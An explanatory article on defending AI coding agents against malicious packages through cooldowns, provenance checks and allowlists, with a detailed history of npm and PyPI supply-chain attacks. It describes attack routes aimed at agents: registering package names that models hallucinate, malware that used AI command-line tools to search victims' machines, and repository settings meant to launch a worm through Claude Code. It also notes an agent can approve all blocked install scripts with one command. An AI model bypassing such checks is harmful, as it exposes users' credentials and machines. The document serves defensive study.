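# Waiting periods, provenance checks and allowlists for packages installed by AI coding agents

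## What happens when a coding agent installs a package

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks described in ordinary language. The model plans the work, edits files, runs commands and tests the result. The harness is the software around the model that executes its commands, shows it the results and manages its permissions. Almost every project an agent works on relies on packages, which are bundles of code that other people published for reuse. Packages come from a registry, a public or private server such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Agents now choose and install packages themselves, often without anyone reading the package name first, and a malicious package can run code on the machine that installs it.

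Three checks can stop an agent from installing such a package. A cooldown, also called a waiting period or minimum release age, blocks a version until it has been public for a minimum time. A provenance check verifies a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source repository, commit and build process produced a package file. An allowlist names the only packages, publishers or registries that an agent may use. None of these checks involves reading the package's code, so they need little computation on each install, but this also limits what they can catch.

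### From request to running code

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a small web service in JavaScript without naming a package. The model chooses Fastify, a web framework it remembers from its training data. In other cases the name comes from the project's documentation or an error message. A model relying on memory can also invent a plausible package name, and an attacker could register this hallucinated name. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, give the example of "numpyfast", which sounds like a faster version of the numerical library NumPy but does not exist on PyPI.

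The agent can now add a package name and version to the manifest, the file that lists the packages requested for a project (`package.json` in JavaScript). Or it can run `npm install fastify`, which uses npm, a JavaScript package manager, to fetch the package. A version the agent types usually comes from what the model learned in training, which doesn't cover later releases. If the command doesn't specify a version, npm checks the registry. According to npm's documentation, it then installs the release tagged "latest", or the newest compatible one if the latest does not support the local version of Node.js, the program that runs the JavaScript.

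Sharma and colleagues measured how often agents choose an outdated package version. They wrote 60 tasks across six package ecosystems, each asking for a feature without mentioning any dependency, and ran every task three times through Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and through OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus declared a version older than the latest release in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and DeepSeek did so in 54 of 139 (39%). Many of these runs involved GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which has no install command to look up a version. Both agents declared outdated versions in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs. Without GitHub Actions, the rates drop to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version on npm or PyPI, though the npm result rests on only 9 runs for Opus and 8 for DeepSeek.

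A version the agent remembers may contain security holes that later releases fixed. A version it looks up may be only minutes old, and if an attacker published it, the agent can receive it before anyone has examined it. Sharma and colleagues treat the latest release as the safe choice, and their tool blocks anything older. They point out that a cooldown, by contrast, keeps projects on old versions for longer.

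After the install, the manifest contains a line such as `"fastify": "^5.6.0"`. The three-part number follows semantic versioning. npm advises publishers to raise the first part (major) for changes that break existing uses, the second (minor) for compatible new features and the third (patch) for compatible bug fixes. The caret, which npm adds by default, turns the number into a range of versions.

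| Entry in the manifest | Versions it allows |
|---|---|
| `5.6.0` | 5.6.0 only |
| `~5.6.0` | 5.6.0 and later patches, such as 5.6.3 |
| `^5.6.0` | 5.6.0 and anything later that still starts with 5, such as 5.8.1 |
| `*` | any stable version |

The resolver, the part of a package manager that picks which version of each package to install, checks a project's version range against the versions in the registry at that moment. If Fastify's maintainers publish 5.8.1 tonight, a fresh install tomorrow can pick up 5.8.1 even though nobody has edited the project. Bug fixes reach millions of projects this way. But the version number is only the publisher's description of the change, so someone who has taken over a maintainer's account can label any code a patch, and every project with a matching range can then receive it.

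The agent considered only Fastify, but the resolver then does the same for the packages that Fastify needs, and for the packages those need. These are called transitive dependencies. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

npm records the outcome in a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every chosen package, its download address and usually its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. *The package-lock.json guide* shows the difference with this same framework: the manifest allows `^5.6.0`, the lockfile records exactly 5.6.0, and a later install that relied on the range alone might choose 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. With the lockfile in place, according to npm's *package-lock.json*, later installs can reproduce the identical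 set of packages whatever has appeared in the meantime.

How strictly npm follows the lockfile depends on the command. If the manifest and lockfile don't match, `npm install` resolves new versions and rewrites the lockfile, while `npm ci` stops with an error and never changes either file. But `npm ci` cannot add an individual package, according to npm's documentation, so an agent adding a new one has to use `npm install`, and that package has no lockfile entry yet. The lockfile's hash doesn't protect this first install either, because it only shows that a file matches one recorded earlier. If the recorded file was malicious, later installs from the lockfile will reproduce it.

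The package manager now downloads and unpacks the files. Some packages also contain an install script, code that runs automatically during installation, typically to compile a component for the local machine. For most of npm's history, `npm install` ran these scripts for every package, including transitive dependencies. This changed in July 2026 with npm 12, which doesn't run dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that the block covers packages that have no script of their own but contain native code npm would otherwise compile automatically. Another package manager, pnpm, had switched off dependency scripts in January 2025, according to blog.stephane-robert.info, and a third, Bun, runs them only for packages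 on a trusted list.

Under the new default, npm skips unapproved scripts and lists them at the end of the install. According to npm's documentation, approving a script adds an entry to `package.json` that by default covers only the version under review. A single command approves everything on the list, and an agent with command-line access can run it as easily as a person can.

Older versions of npm still run install scripts, and Python has an equivalent. Bagmar and Saraf describe `pip install` as executing arbitrary code through a file called `setup.py`. This happens when pip builds a package from source, but not when it installs a prebuilt package. Blocking install scripts doesn't stop a package's ordinary code, which runs as soon as a program imports it, and an agent usually tests a package right after installing it. In both cases, the code normally runs with the user's permissions, so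 it can read the user's files and use the user's network connection.

### When an agent takes the developer's place

A developer who types the same command as an agent gets the same resolver and the same scripts. Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install gap" for the underlying weakness, which is that nothing checks a package's authenticity, name or version between when someone reads its name in a document and when its code runs. They argue that the gap has been survivable because developers pause briefly before pressing Enter and may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. That pause offers limited protection. The same paper cites a measurement by Tschacher of 45,334 installations of typosquats (packages whose names are near-misses of popular ones) in two weeks, long before coding agents existed. An agent that runs commands without asking removes even this chance to catch a mistake.

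Harnesses can restore the pause by asking for permission. Claude Code did so by default before running commands or modifying files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it makes it unlikely that users read every package name carefully.

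In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which cuts routine prompts while keeping automated security checks, the default on several of its paid plans. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The comparison was with the review people actually gave, and general checks on dangerous commands differ from checks on packages. Bagmar and Saraf examined Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent and found that none came with an automated step to verify a package's existence, source or known vulnerabilities before installing it. Users can add one through a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a command, and that can block the action.

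Agents also tend to install packages from scratch more often than people do. A developer may install a project's packages once and work with them for weeks. An agent often gets a new container or a temporary copy of the code for each task, and a brand-new project has no lockfile at all. An agent repairing a broken build may also regenerate an existing lockfile. Each time, every version range resolves again to whatever version is available in the registry at that moment. The more often a team's agents resolve versions this way, the more likely one of them is to do it during a malicious version's live time, the period between its publication and its removal from the registry.

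Once a malicious package runs, it can steal credentials from the developer's machine. These include SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers), cloud passwords and access tokens, many of them stored in plain files or in environment variables, the named settings that programs inherit when they start. Claude Code can generally read files without interruption, as Mboizi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, but a malicious package does not need the agent's help, because the install command runs in the developer's environment and the package inherits it. If a stolen token allows uploads to a registry, the attacker can publish the next malicious release under the victim's name. With trusted publishing, a build system uploads packages using a short-lived identity, so there is no stored upload password or token to steal.

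### Dependency choices by agents and by people

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of the dependency versions that agents and people choose. The researchers took pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 2,807 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, and reconstructed each manifest before and after the change. This gave them 117,062 additions, removals and updates of dependencies across seven ecosystems. For every version added or updated to, they looked for security advisories that were already public at the time of the pull request, so its author could have known about every vulnerability they counted.

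| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the collection | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable choices needing a major-version upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
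| Vulnerable dependencies fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a known-vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people, but the gap was less than one percentage point. More than a third of the agents' vulnerable choices needed a new major version to fix, which implies breaking changes. That would fit models recalling old release lines, although the study did not test for a cause. The net figures look worst for agents but are the weakest evidence, because people may have opened more pull requests to fix vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' tasks differed, so they use the human numbers as context and did not statistically compare the groups' overall behavior.

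The data also come from the agents of 2025 and cover only packages that reached a manifest in a pull request, so they miss any package that an agent installed, tried and dropped. How often agents add dependencies is also uncertain. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used the same collection, restricted to four languages, and found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added any new dependency, 2,128 dependencies in all. The percentages in Singla and colleagues' paper imply roughly 24,000 additions by agents. Their paper covers more ecosystems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of it probably comes from differences in how the two teams extracted dependencies from the changes.

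Models without tools do far worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state package versions from memory. Of the tasks where a model stated versions, 36.70% to 55.70% included at least one version with a known vulnerability, depending on the model. These rates are per task rather than per dependency, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2.46%. They do suggest that access to a registry and to a project's existing files helps agents considerably in avoiding vulnerable versions.

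Singla et al. and Wang et al. both counted known vulnerabilities, which are mostly honest mistakes. A malicious release usually has no advisory in its first hours, so both teams would have counted it as a safe choice if an agent or a person had picked it that early.

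## Learning from past attacks on npm and PyPI

Some attacks on npm and PyPI lasted about two hours, while one malicious npm package stayed up for more than two years. Most of the difference comes from how many people use the package and how well the attacker hides the code. When an attacker takes over a popular package and publishes code that does its damage as soon as it runs, the code reaches so many machines at once that somebody notices within hours. Malicious code can go unnoticed for weeks or longer if it activates only in rare circumstances or if hardly anyone looks at the package. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* similarly says that a cooldown works against a malicious version that spreads and is discovered quickly, but does little against a backdoor that lies dormant in a release.

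### Attacks on popular packages

On September 8, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of 18 npm packages, including chalk, which colors terminal text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. So many other packages depend on these 18 that Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025) puts their combined downloads at over 2.6 billion a week. The attacker gained access by phishing one maintainer's login. The malicious code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any web app that loaded it, so that payments would go to the attacker. According to GitHub, the malicious versions were live for roughly two hours before the community spotted them and npm removed them.

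Developers who installed these versions were harmed less than they could have been, because the code targeted visitors to their websites rather than the developers' own credentials. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a researcher who found it remarkable that the attackers hadn't been more ambitious. An attack on Nx two weeks earlier had stolen developers' credentials.

In August 2025, an attacker published malicious releases of Nx, a build tool with as many as six million weekly downloads. In their post-mortem, the maintainers traced the attack to a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow, which let an outsider steal the project's npm publishing token. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* (2026) dates the malicious releases to 22:32 UTC on August 26. npm received a warning at 02:44 and removed the releases within an hour, so they were live for four to five hours. Datadog's *The case for dependency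 cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives about four hours, plus another hour to cut off the attacker's access. The maintainers learned of the attack from a user's report on GitHub.

The Nx malware took SSH keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials from thousands of developers. It also used AI command-line tools already on the victim's machine to help search that machine, which Schneider describes as a first for this kind of attack. Any machine set up for a command-line coding agent has such a tool, with whatever access its owner has given it.

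The attack on axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, took far more preparation. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the post-mortem by axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. The attackers impersonated other people, invited him to a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, and gained control of his PC. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group.

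Attackers published axios 1.14.1 at about 00:21 UTC on March 31, 2026. They published version 0.30.4, for projects still on the old release line, 39 minutes later. npm removed both at around 03:30, according to Trend Micro, so the first was live for about three hours. Both versions added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, on macOS, Windows and Linux.

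Microsoft says axios is downloaded over 70 million times a week. Datadog says over 100 million, and that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* gives over 300 million a week, which looks more like a monthly total.

The attack continued after it was detected. Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity reported the compromise on axios's GitHub page, but the attackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and deleted Kurmi's reports. Another maintainer responded, but had fewer permissions than the hijacked account. According to Datadog, they could neither revoke the account's access nor prevent the attackers from undoing fixes. The releases stayed up until npm removed them.

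A week earlier, on March 24, a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common interface to many language models. Datadog reports that the group had already compromised several other projects, including the security scanner Trivy. According to Schneider, the attackers are suspected of getting access to LiteLLM through the Trivy compromise. Trend Micro reports that they then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process on GitHub.

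Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware because of a bug in it. The malware was meant to collect credentials quietly, but the bug made it start process after process until the machine crashed. Trend Micro believes that nobody would have noticed better-written code. That is speculation, since a scanner might have found it later, but the malware would probably have stayed live longer.

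According to PyPI's unusually precise timeline (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, blocking further downloads. The total exposure was 2 hours and 32 minutes (the intervals are rounded). Three days later, PyPI handled a related attack on the package telnyx with less manual work because reports from people it trusts, which carry extra weight, triggered an automatic quarantine.

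InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads of a compromised version, but PyPI's figures suggest more than 100,000 over the full exposure period. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of them take the newest version. An agent that runs `pip install litellm` without specifying a version also takes the newest one.

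Schneider describes two more attacks on PyPI that spring with similar timing. On April 22, three malicious releases of xinference, a package for running AI models, stayed available until some hours after the first user report. On May 19, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package, within 35 minutes. Microsoft withdrew them about two hours after the first upload. The durabletask releases had no matching entries in the project's GitHub repository, which suggests that someone had stolen an upload token or taken over an account.

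A malicious release that is live for only two hours can still be installed, because plenty of software updates faster than that. Datadog found that half of the organizations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

### Worms

The axios and LiteLLM attackers chose which packages to target, whereas the Shai-Hulud worms spread on their own. These worms search each infected machine for npm tokens and use them to publish infected versions of the packages that the token's owner maintains. Other developers install those versions, which infect their machines in turn.

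The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025, when a developer, Daniel Pereira, publicly reported it. A second followed on November 24. It spread faster and could damage a machine if it failed to steal credentials there, according to Checkmarx's *Shai-Hulud’s Second Coming* (2025). Checkmarx considered it contained eight days later, on December 2, after more than 24 hours without a new infection. Individual releases were live for different lengths of time, depending on how quickly npm or the maintainer removed them. Datadog counts over 1,300 npm packages hit by the Nx attack and these two worms together.

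Smaller attacks related to Shai-Hulud followed in 2026. Snyk's *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* (2026) describes one on April 29 against four packages used in SAP development. People claiming to belong to TeamPCP then released the worm's source code and invited others to modify it, as TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports. After that, a resemblance to Shai-Hulud was weak evidence of who was behind an attack. On June 1, another attack hit at least 32 packages from Red Hat's cloud services, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

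ChainDrop, the largest of these later worms, struck on August 4, 2026. An attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains the storage library keyv and several caching packages. The attacker added malicious code to Wray's repositories, and his automated release process published it. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that keyv 6.0.0 went live at 09:35 UTC and that ten more malicious releases followed by 10:28. *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) puts the eleven packages' combined weekly downloads at about 515 million, but notes that this total counts many of the same installs several times because the packages depend on one another.

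The worm began to spread before most of those releases were out. An infected version of an unrelated package appeared at 09:38, three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. By 13:20 the worm had used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of 433 packages, many of them belonging to companies such as ServiceTitan and Qlik.

Reports came in almost as quickly. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) lists three GitHub issues that were opened between 09:49 and 09:51 and later became unavailable. Likhith dates the first public alarm to 10:17. npm began removing releases at 10:39, but at 11:16 Snyk still found eight of the eleven malicious versions of Wray's packages tagged "latest", including keyv's. All eleven were gone by 18:10, but at least two infected packages from other publishers were still up, more than seven hours after the worm first reached those publishers.

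Because keyv 6.0.0 was tagged "latest", an agent adding keyv to a project that morning with a plain `npm install keyv` would have installed it. A project whose manifest specified `^5.6.0` would not have picked it up, because 6.0.0 was a new major version. The malicious releases of two other widely used packages, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, were numbered as patch releases, which ordinary version ranges accept.

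Nobody has a reliable count of ChainDrop's victims, and even the number of infected packages depends on the source. Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions at 18:10 UTC on August 4. Ten minutes earlier, Raj had verified 384 packages and 1,136 versions. Because the two counts are so close in time, the gap probably comes from what each team accepted as confirmed. TechRadar cites the security company Aikido's count of 868 packages and 1,381 versions.

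There is much less evidence of actual infections. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, across five accounts, that matched the worm's method of leaking stolen data. The oldest of these dates from May 11, almost three months before the attack, so earlier worms may have created some of them. Unit 42 calls the five accounts possible victims.

ChainDrop's packages relied on an install script, which npm 12, released the month before, would not have run by default. Unit 42 warns that taking down a malicious release doesn't remove it from lockfiles, caches and private mirrors, so new infections can follow long afterwards.

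The attacker had also added settings files to the keyv repository, meant to run the worm when a developer opened the project in VS Code or started Claude Code in it. Unit 42 found that only the VS Code method worked. In June, a related worm had spread through Microsoft's repositories with similar files, and GitHub disabled 73 of those repositories, according to Schneider. Cooldowns, provenance checks and allowlists for packages don't help here, because opening a repository doesn't install a package.

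### Attacks that lasted

The best-known npm attack in which the attacker waited before adding malicious code took place in 2018. Dominic Tarr, who had written event-stream, a library for handling streams of data, no longer used it and gave the publishing rights to a stranger who offered to maintain it. On September 9 the new maintainer released version 3.3.6, which added a dependency called flatmap-stream that was harmless at first. On October 5 a new version of flatmap-stream added malicious code, which could then reach any project that used event-stream 3.3.6 and had a version range that matched the new release.

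event-stream had around two million weekly downloads, but the code stayed inactive in nearly all the projects that installed it. It activated only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, where it stole the keys of customers with large balances. Developers elsewhere noticed only a warning about an outdated cryptographic function. A student, Ayrton Sparling, followed that trail to flatmap-stream and reported it on November 20. npm removed the package on November 26, after 52 days.

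Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful changes to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and became a co-maintainer. Version 5.6.0, released on February 24, 2024, contained a backdoor that would let its author run commands on affected computers through OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins. The project distributes its releases through its own website and Linux distributions, not npm or PyPI, but this method would work on any registry.

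Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the database PostgreSQL, noticed that logins on his test system were taking about half a second longer and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on the oss-security mailing list on March 29, 34 days after the release. By then the backdoor was in test and fast-moving versions of several Linux distributions, but not in the stable versions that most servers run. Stable distributions wait months before they adopt new software, which in effect gave their users a long cooldown.

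Both of these attackers hid code inside software that many people already trusted. The MALFEX packages lasted even longer and took much less effort. *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers an investigation by the security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx. The companies believe that one person published 12 npm packages from August 2023 onward, eight of them malicious. The attacker didn't need to steal publishing rights, since anyone can publish a new package under an unused name. The malicious packages stole data from Windows computers or gave the attacker remote control of them.

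The package function-flag accounts for 37,419 of the group's 40,767 downloads. It first appeared in July 2024, and its newest version dates from August 4, 2025. On October 7, 2026, it and two of the others were still available on npm, partly because so few people used these packages. All eight together were downloaded about as many times in three years as LiteLLM's malicious release was in a few hours. Public advisories also didn't cover some of the packages, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026), so a tool that only compares packages with known advisories could have missed them.

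It is less clear whether indexed-btree, a malicious npm package that imitated the legitimate sorted-btree, was a long-lived attack. An npm user uploaded it on June 18, 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that it was gone by September 22 but doesn't give the removal date, so it was live for at most 96 days and could have been live for much less.

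The package had no install script. Its malicious code was in the library itself, ran when a program called a particular function, and then deleted its own traces. The campaign may have earned the attacker 109 ether, worth about €231,000. The Hacker News also reports millions of downloads. Automated traffic can inflate download counts, and this one is surprisingly high for an imitation of a specialized library.

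Checkmarx, which analyzed indexed-btree, sees it as a response to npm 12 blocking install scripts. The package first appeared before npm 12 came out in July, so its author could only have been reacting to advance notice of the change. Attackers had already managed without install scripts in event-stream, chalk and xinference, where the malicious code ran as part of the application. The malware in a July attack on the AsyncAPI packages ran the same way, and Microsoft (2026) notes that turning off install scripts would not have stopped it.

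Someone had caught a very similar package almost immediately. OSV's *MAL-2026-6193* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes ordered-btree, another imitation of sorted-btree with malicious code in the same function. The entry is dated June 19, one day after indexed-btree was uploaded. The two packages probably came from the same attacker. If so, catching one early didn't necessarily lead anyone to the other. Checkmarx links ten more packages to the same operation.

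### Which checks would have stopped these attacks

The seven-day cooldown that Schneider recommends would have kept out all the fast attacks on individual packages and most of what the worms published. This assumes that other people still find the malware in the meantime. The person who discovered the LiteLLM malware had installed the release within about an hour of its publication. A seven-day cooldown would not have helped against event-stream, XZ or MALFEX.

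An allowlist of package names would have blocked MALFEX and indexed-btree, because nobody had a reason to approve those names. It does not help when an attacker takes over a package already on the list, unless the attack adds a new dependency. The event-stream attack added flatmap-stream and the axios attack added plain-crypto-js, so an allowlist that also covered transitive dependencies would have stopped both installs.

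How well provenance checks work depends on how the attacker published. Saayman's project normally releases axios 1.x through GitHub, but the attackers uploaded 1.14.1 by hand with a stolen token. Likhith calls the missing publishing record the clearest sign that something was wrong. ChainDrop's first releases came out of Wray's real release process and had valid attestations, as did the malicious TanStack releases in May. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) on keyv, provenance attests the integrity of the build, not of the source. Most of the infected packages that ChainDrop published afterwards had no attestation, according to Raj. A missing attestation could only have served as a warning sign for projects whose earlier releases had one.

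| Attack | Live time | How the attacker could publish | Seven-day cooldown | Provenance check | Allowlist of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream (2018) | 52 days | Maintainer handed over the rights | No | Uncertain; npm had no attestations yet | Yes, if it covered transitive dependencies |
| MALFEX (from 2023) | Over 2 years for function-flag | Attacker's own packages | No | Uncertain; an attacker can attest their own builds | Yes |
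| XZ Utils (2024) | 34 days | Attacker became co-maintainer | No | Uncertain; part of the backdoor was only in the release files, not the repository | No |
| Nx (August 2025) | 4–5 hours | Token stolen through a GitHub workflow | Yes | Probably; the upload bypassed the normal build | No |
| chalk and debug (September 2025) | About 2 hours | Phishing | Yes | Uncertain; depends on whether earlier releases had attestations | No |
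| Shai-Hulud worms (September and November 2025) | Varied; second outbreak contained in 8 days | Stolen tokens | Probably, for most releases | Uncertain; varied by package | No |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Hijacked maintainer accounts | Yes | Uncertain; depends on whether earlier releases had attestations | No |
| axios (March 2026) | About 3 hours | Maintainer's PC taken over | Yes | Yes for 1.14.1; uncertain for 0.30.4 | Yes, if it covered transitive dependencies |
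| indexed-btree (June 2026) | At most 96 days | Attacker's own package | Uncertain; removal date unknown | Uncertain; an attacker can attest their own builds | Yes |
| ChainDrop, first 11 packages (August 2026) | Over 1.5 hours for keyv; all removed within 9 hours | Hijacked GitHub account | Yes | No | No |
| ChainDrop, later packages (August 2026) | Varied; some over 7 hours | Stolen tokens | Probably | Uncertain; only where attestations were normal | No |

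## Choosing how long to wait

A cooldown works when somebody finds a malicious release and the registry removes it before the waiting period ends. How long to wait therefore depends mostly on how quickly that usually happens. Waiting periods vary widely among existing tools. According to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, while the security company Snyk delays its automatic upgrades by 21 days. Most published recommendations are between one and seven days.

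### The argument for waiting

Automated updates can spread a malicious release within minutes. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, pushed the malicious axios version to a public repository five minutes after its upload. At least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version during the attack. Of the 527 that GitGuardian could still examine, 313 had received the change as a direct push to a branch, with no pull request for anyone to review. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, the developer Simon Willison considers automatically applying upgrades on the day they come out to be the greatest risk.

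Waiting keeps a project out of this first wave. In the meantime, security companies scan the new release, its maintainers may notice a version they didn't publish, and people who installed it early may report problems. After a week of this, a version can still be malicious, but it is unlikely to be part of a fast attack on a popular package.

If a malicious release stays up for *L* days and a project waits *w* days before installing new releases, the project can install it for *L* − *w* days, or not at all if *w* is at least *L*. A one-day cooldown gives complete protection against a release that stays up for five hours. A seven-day cooldown still leaves 45 days in which the project can install a release that stays up for 52 days.

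### How many past attacks a cooldown would have stopped

William Woodruff, who develops zizmor, a security checker for GitHub workflows, made the best-known case for cooldowns in November 2025. He looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that in eight of them the attacker had less than a week to do damage. He concluded that a seven-day wait offers "an 80-90% reduction in exposure" for free (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). By his count, a 14-day wait would have stopped nine of the ten attacks.

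Ten cases are too few to support such a figure. The figure is also a share of attacks, whereas a project's exposure depends on which packages it uses and how often it updates them. Woodruff, posting as yossarian in a forum discussion of *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, conceded part of this when he agreed with critics that his method had a bias. He added that he would have considered even half the reduction a very good result for a measure that takes so little effort.

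GitHub supports Dependabot's three-day default with a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. GitHub doesn't name the review, but the number of cases, the years and the examples match a blog post by the developer Dani Akash, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*. Akash picked the incidents that developers were most likely to have heard of, looked up how long the malicious code was available in each, and asked whether a seven-day wait would have blocked it. Akash found that the wait would have blocked 11 of the incidents, shortened the exposure in two and failed to block the other eight.

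The review behind the three-day default tested a seven-day wait. By Akash's own figures, eight of the 11 blocked attacks were clearly over within three days. Of the other three, the attack on the PyTorch dependency torchtriton lasted about five days, the one on tj-actions lasted about three, and Akash says only that the one on the Gluestack packages lasted "days".

Akash's choice of cases also distorts the result in both directions. Five of the eight failures, which Akash included for completeness, didn't involve a malicious package in a registry. One of them, Log4Shell, was a mistake in legitimate code. Without these five, the wait would have blocked 11 of 16. But three of those 11 probably shouldn't count as blocked, because the attackers behind the Trivy, tj-actions and reviewdog incidents moved existing version labels on GitHub to point to malicious code. As Schneider explains for Trivy,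 such an attack doesn't need a new version, so a cooldown wouldn't delay it. If these three count as failures, the wait would have blocked eight of 16.

Both reviews also cover only famous attacks, at least five of which appear in both. These attacks mostly hit popular packages, where people notice malware fastest. Most malware gets far less attention. GitHub's advisory database added more than 6,500 entries for malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day.

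Two older studies with broader samples found that malicious packages stayed available for much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) covered malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. On average, 209 days passed before someone publicly reported a package. The median was 67 days, so a minority of very long-lived packages pulled the average up. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) searched three registries and found 339 malicious packages that nobody had reported, most of them on RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. A fifth had been available for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads.

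These figures probably overstate today's delays, because scanning has improved since then. Duan and colleagues' method also overrepresents long-lived malware, since a search for unreported malware can't find packages that a registry removed after two hours. Still, obscure malware can last for years even now, as the MALFEX packages show. This matters for agents that invent package names, because a package that an attacker registered under a plausible name months ago will pass any cooldown a project is likely to set.

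*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a measurement study of package registries, has better data on recent attacks. It reconstructs 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown keeps out 36 of them. The five it misses were versions of two established packages, eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core. A seven-day cooldown keeps out 40, and the remaining release has no known removal time. Three days would have done as well as seven, because none of those 40 stayed online longer than 2.5 days.

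### One, three and seven days compared

The same subtraction works for the chalk, axios and event-stream attacks and the other incidents described earlier. The last three columns show how long a project with each cooldown could still have installed the malicious code.

| Attack | Live time | One-day wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | Never | Never | Never |
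| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Never | Never | Never |
| axios | About 3 hours | Never | Never | Never |
| Nx | 4–5 hours | Never | Never | Never |
| ChainDrop, first 11 packages | Under 9 hours | Never | Never | Never |
| ChainDrop, later packages | Varied; some over 7 hours | Unclear | Probably never | Probably never |
| Shai-Hulud worms | Varied | Unclear | Unclear | Probably never, for most releases |
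| XZ Utils | 34 days | 33 days | 31 days | 27 days |
| event-stream | 52 days | 51 days | 49 days | 45 days |
| indexed-btree | At most 96 days | At most 95 days | At most 93 days | At most 89 days |
| MALFEX (function-flag) | Over 2 years | Over 2 years | Over 2 years | Over 2 years |

All three waits stop the same five attacks, and a nine-hour wait would too. Whether these waits would have stopped the later ChainDrop packages, the Shai-Hulud worms and indexed-btree depends on removal times that nobody has published in full. A cooldown applies to each release separately, so for the worms the relevant time is how long each infected release stayed up. A seven-day wait could therefore still have worked against the second Shai-Hulud outbreak, even though the outbreak took eight days to contain.

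The next table shows all four collections. For Akash's incidents, the one-day figure uses the more exact live time for Nx, which Akash rounds to about a day.

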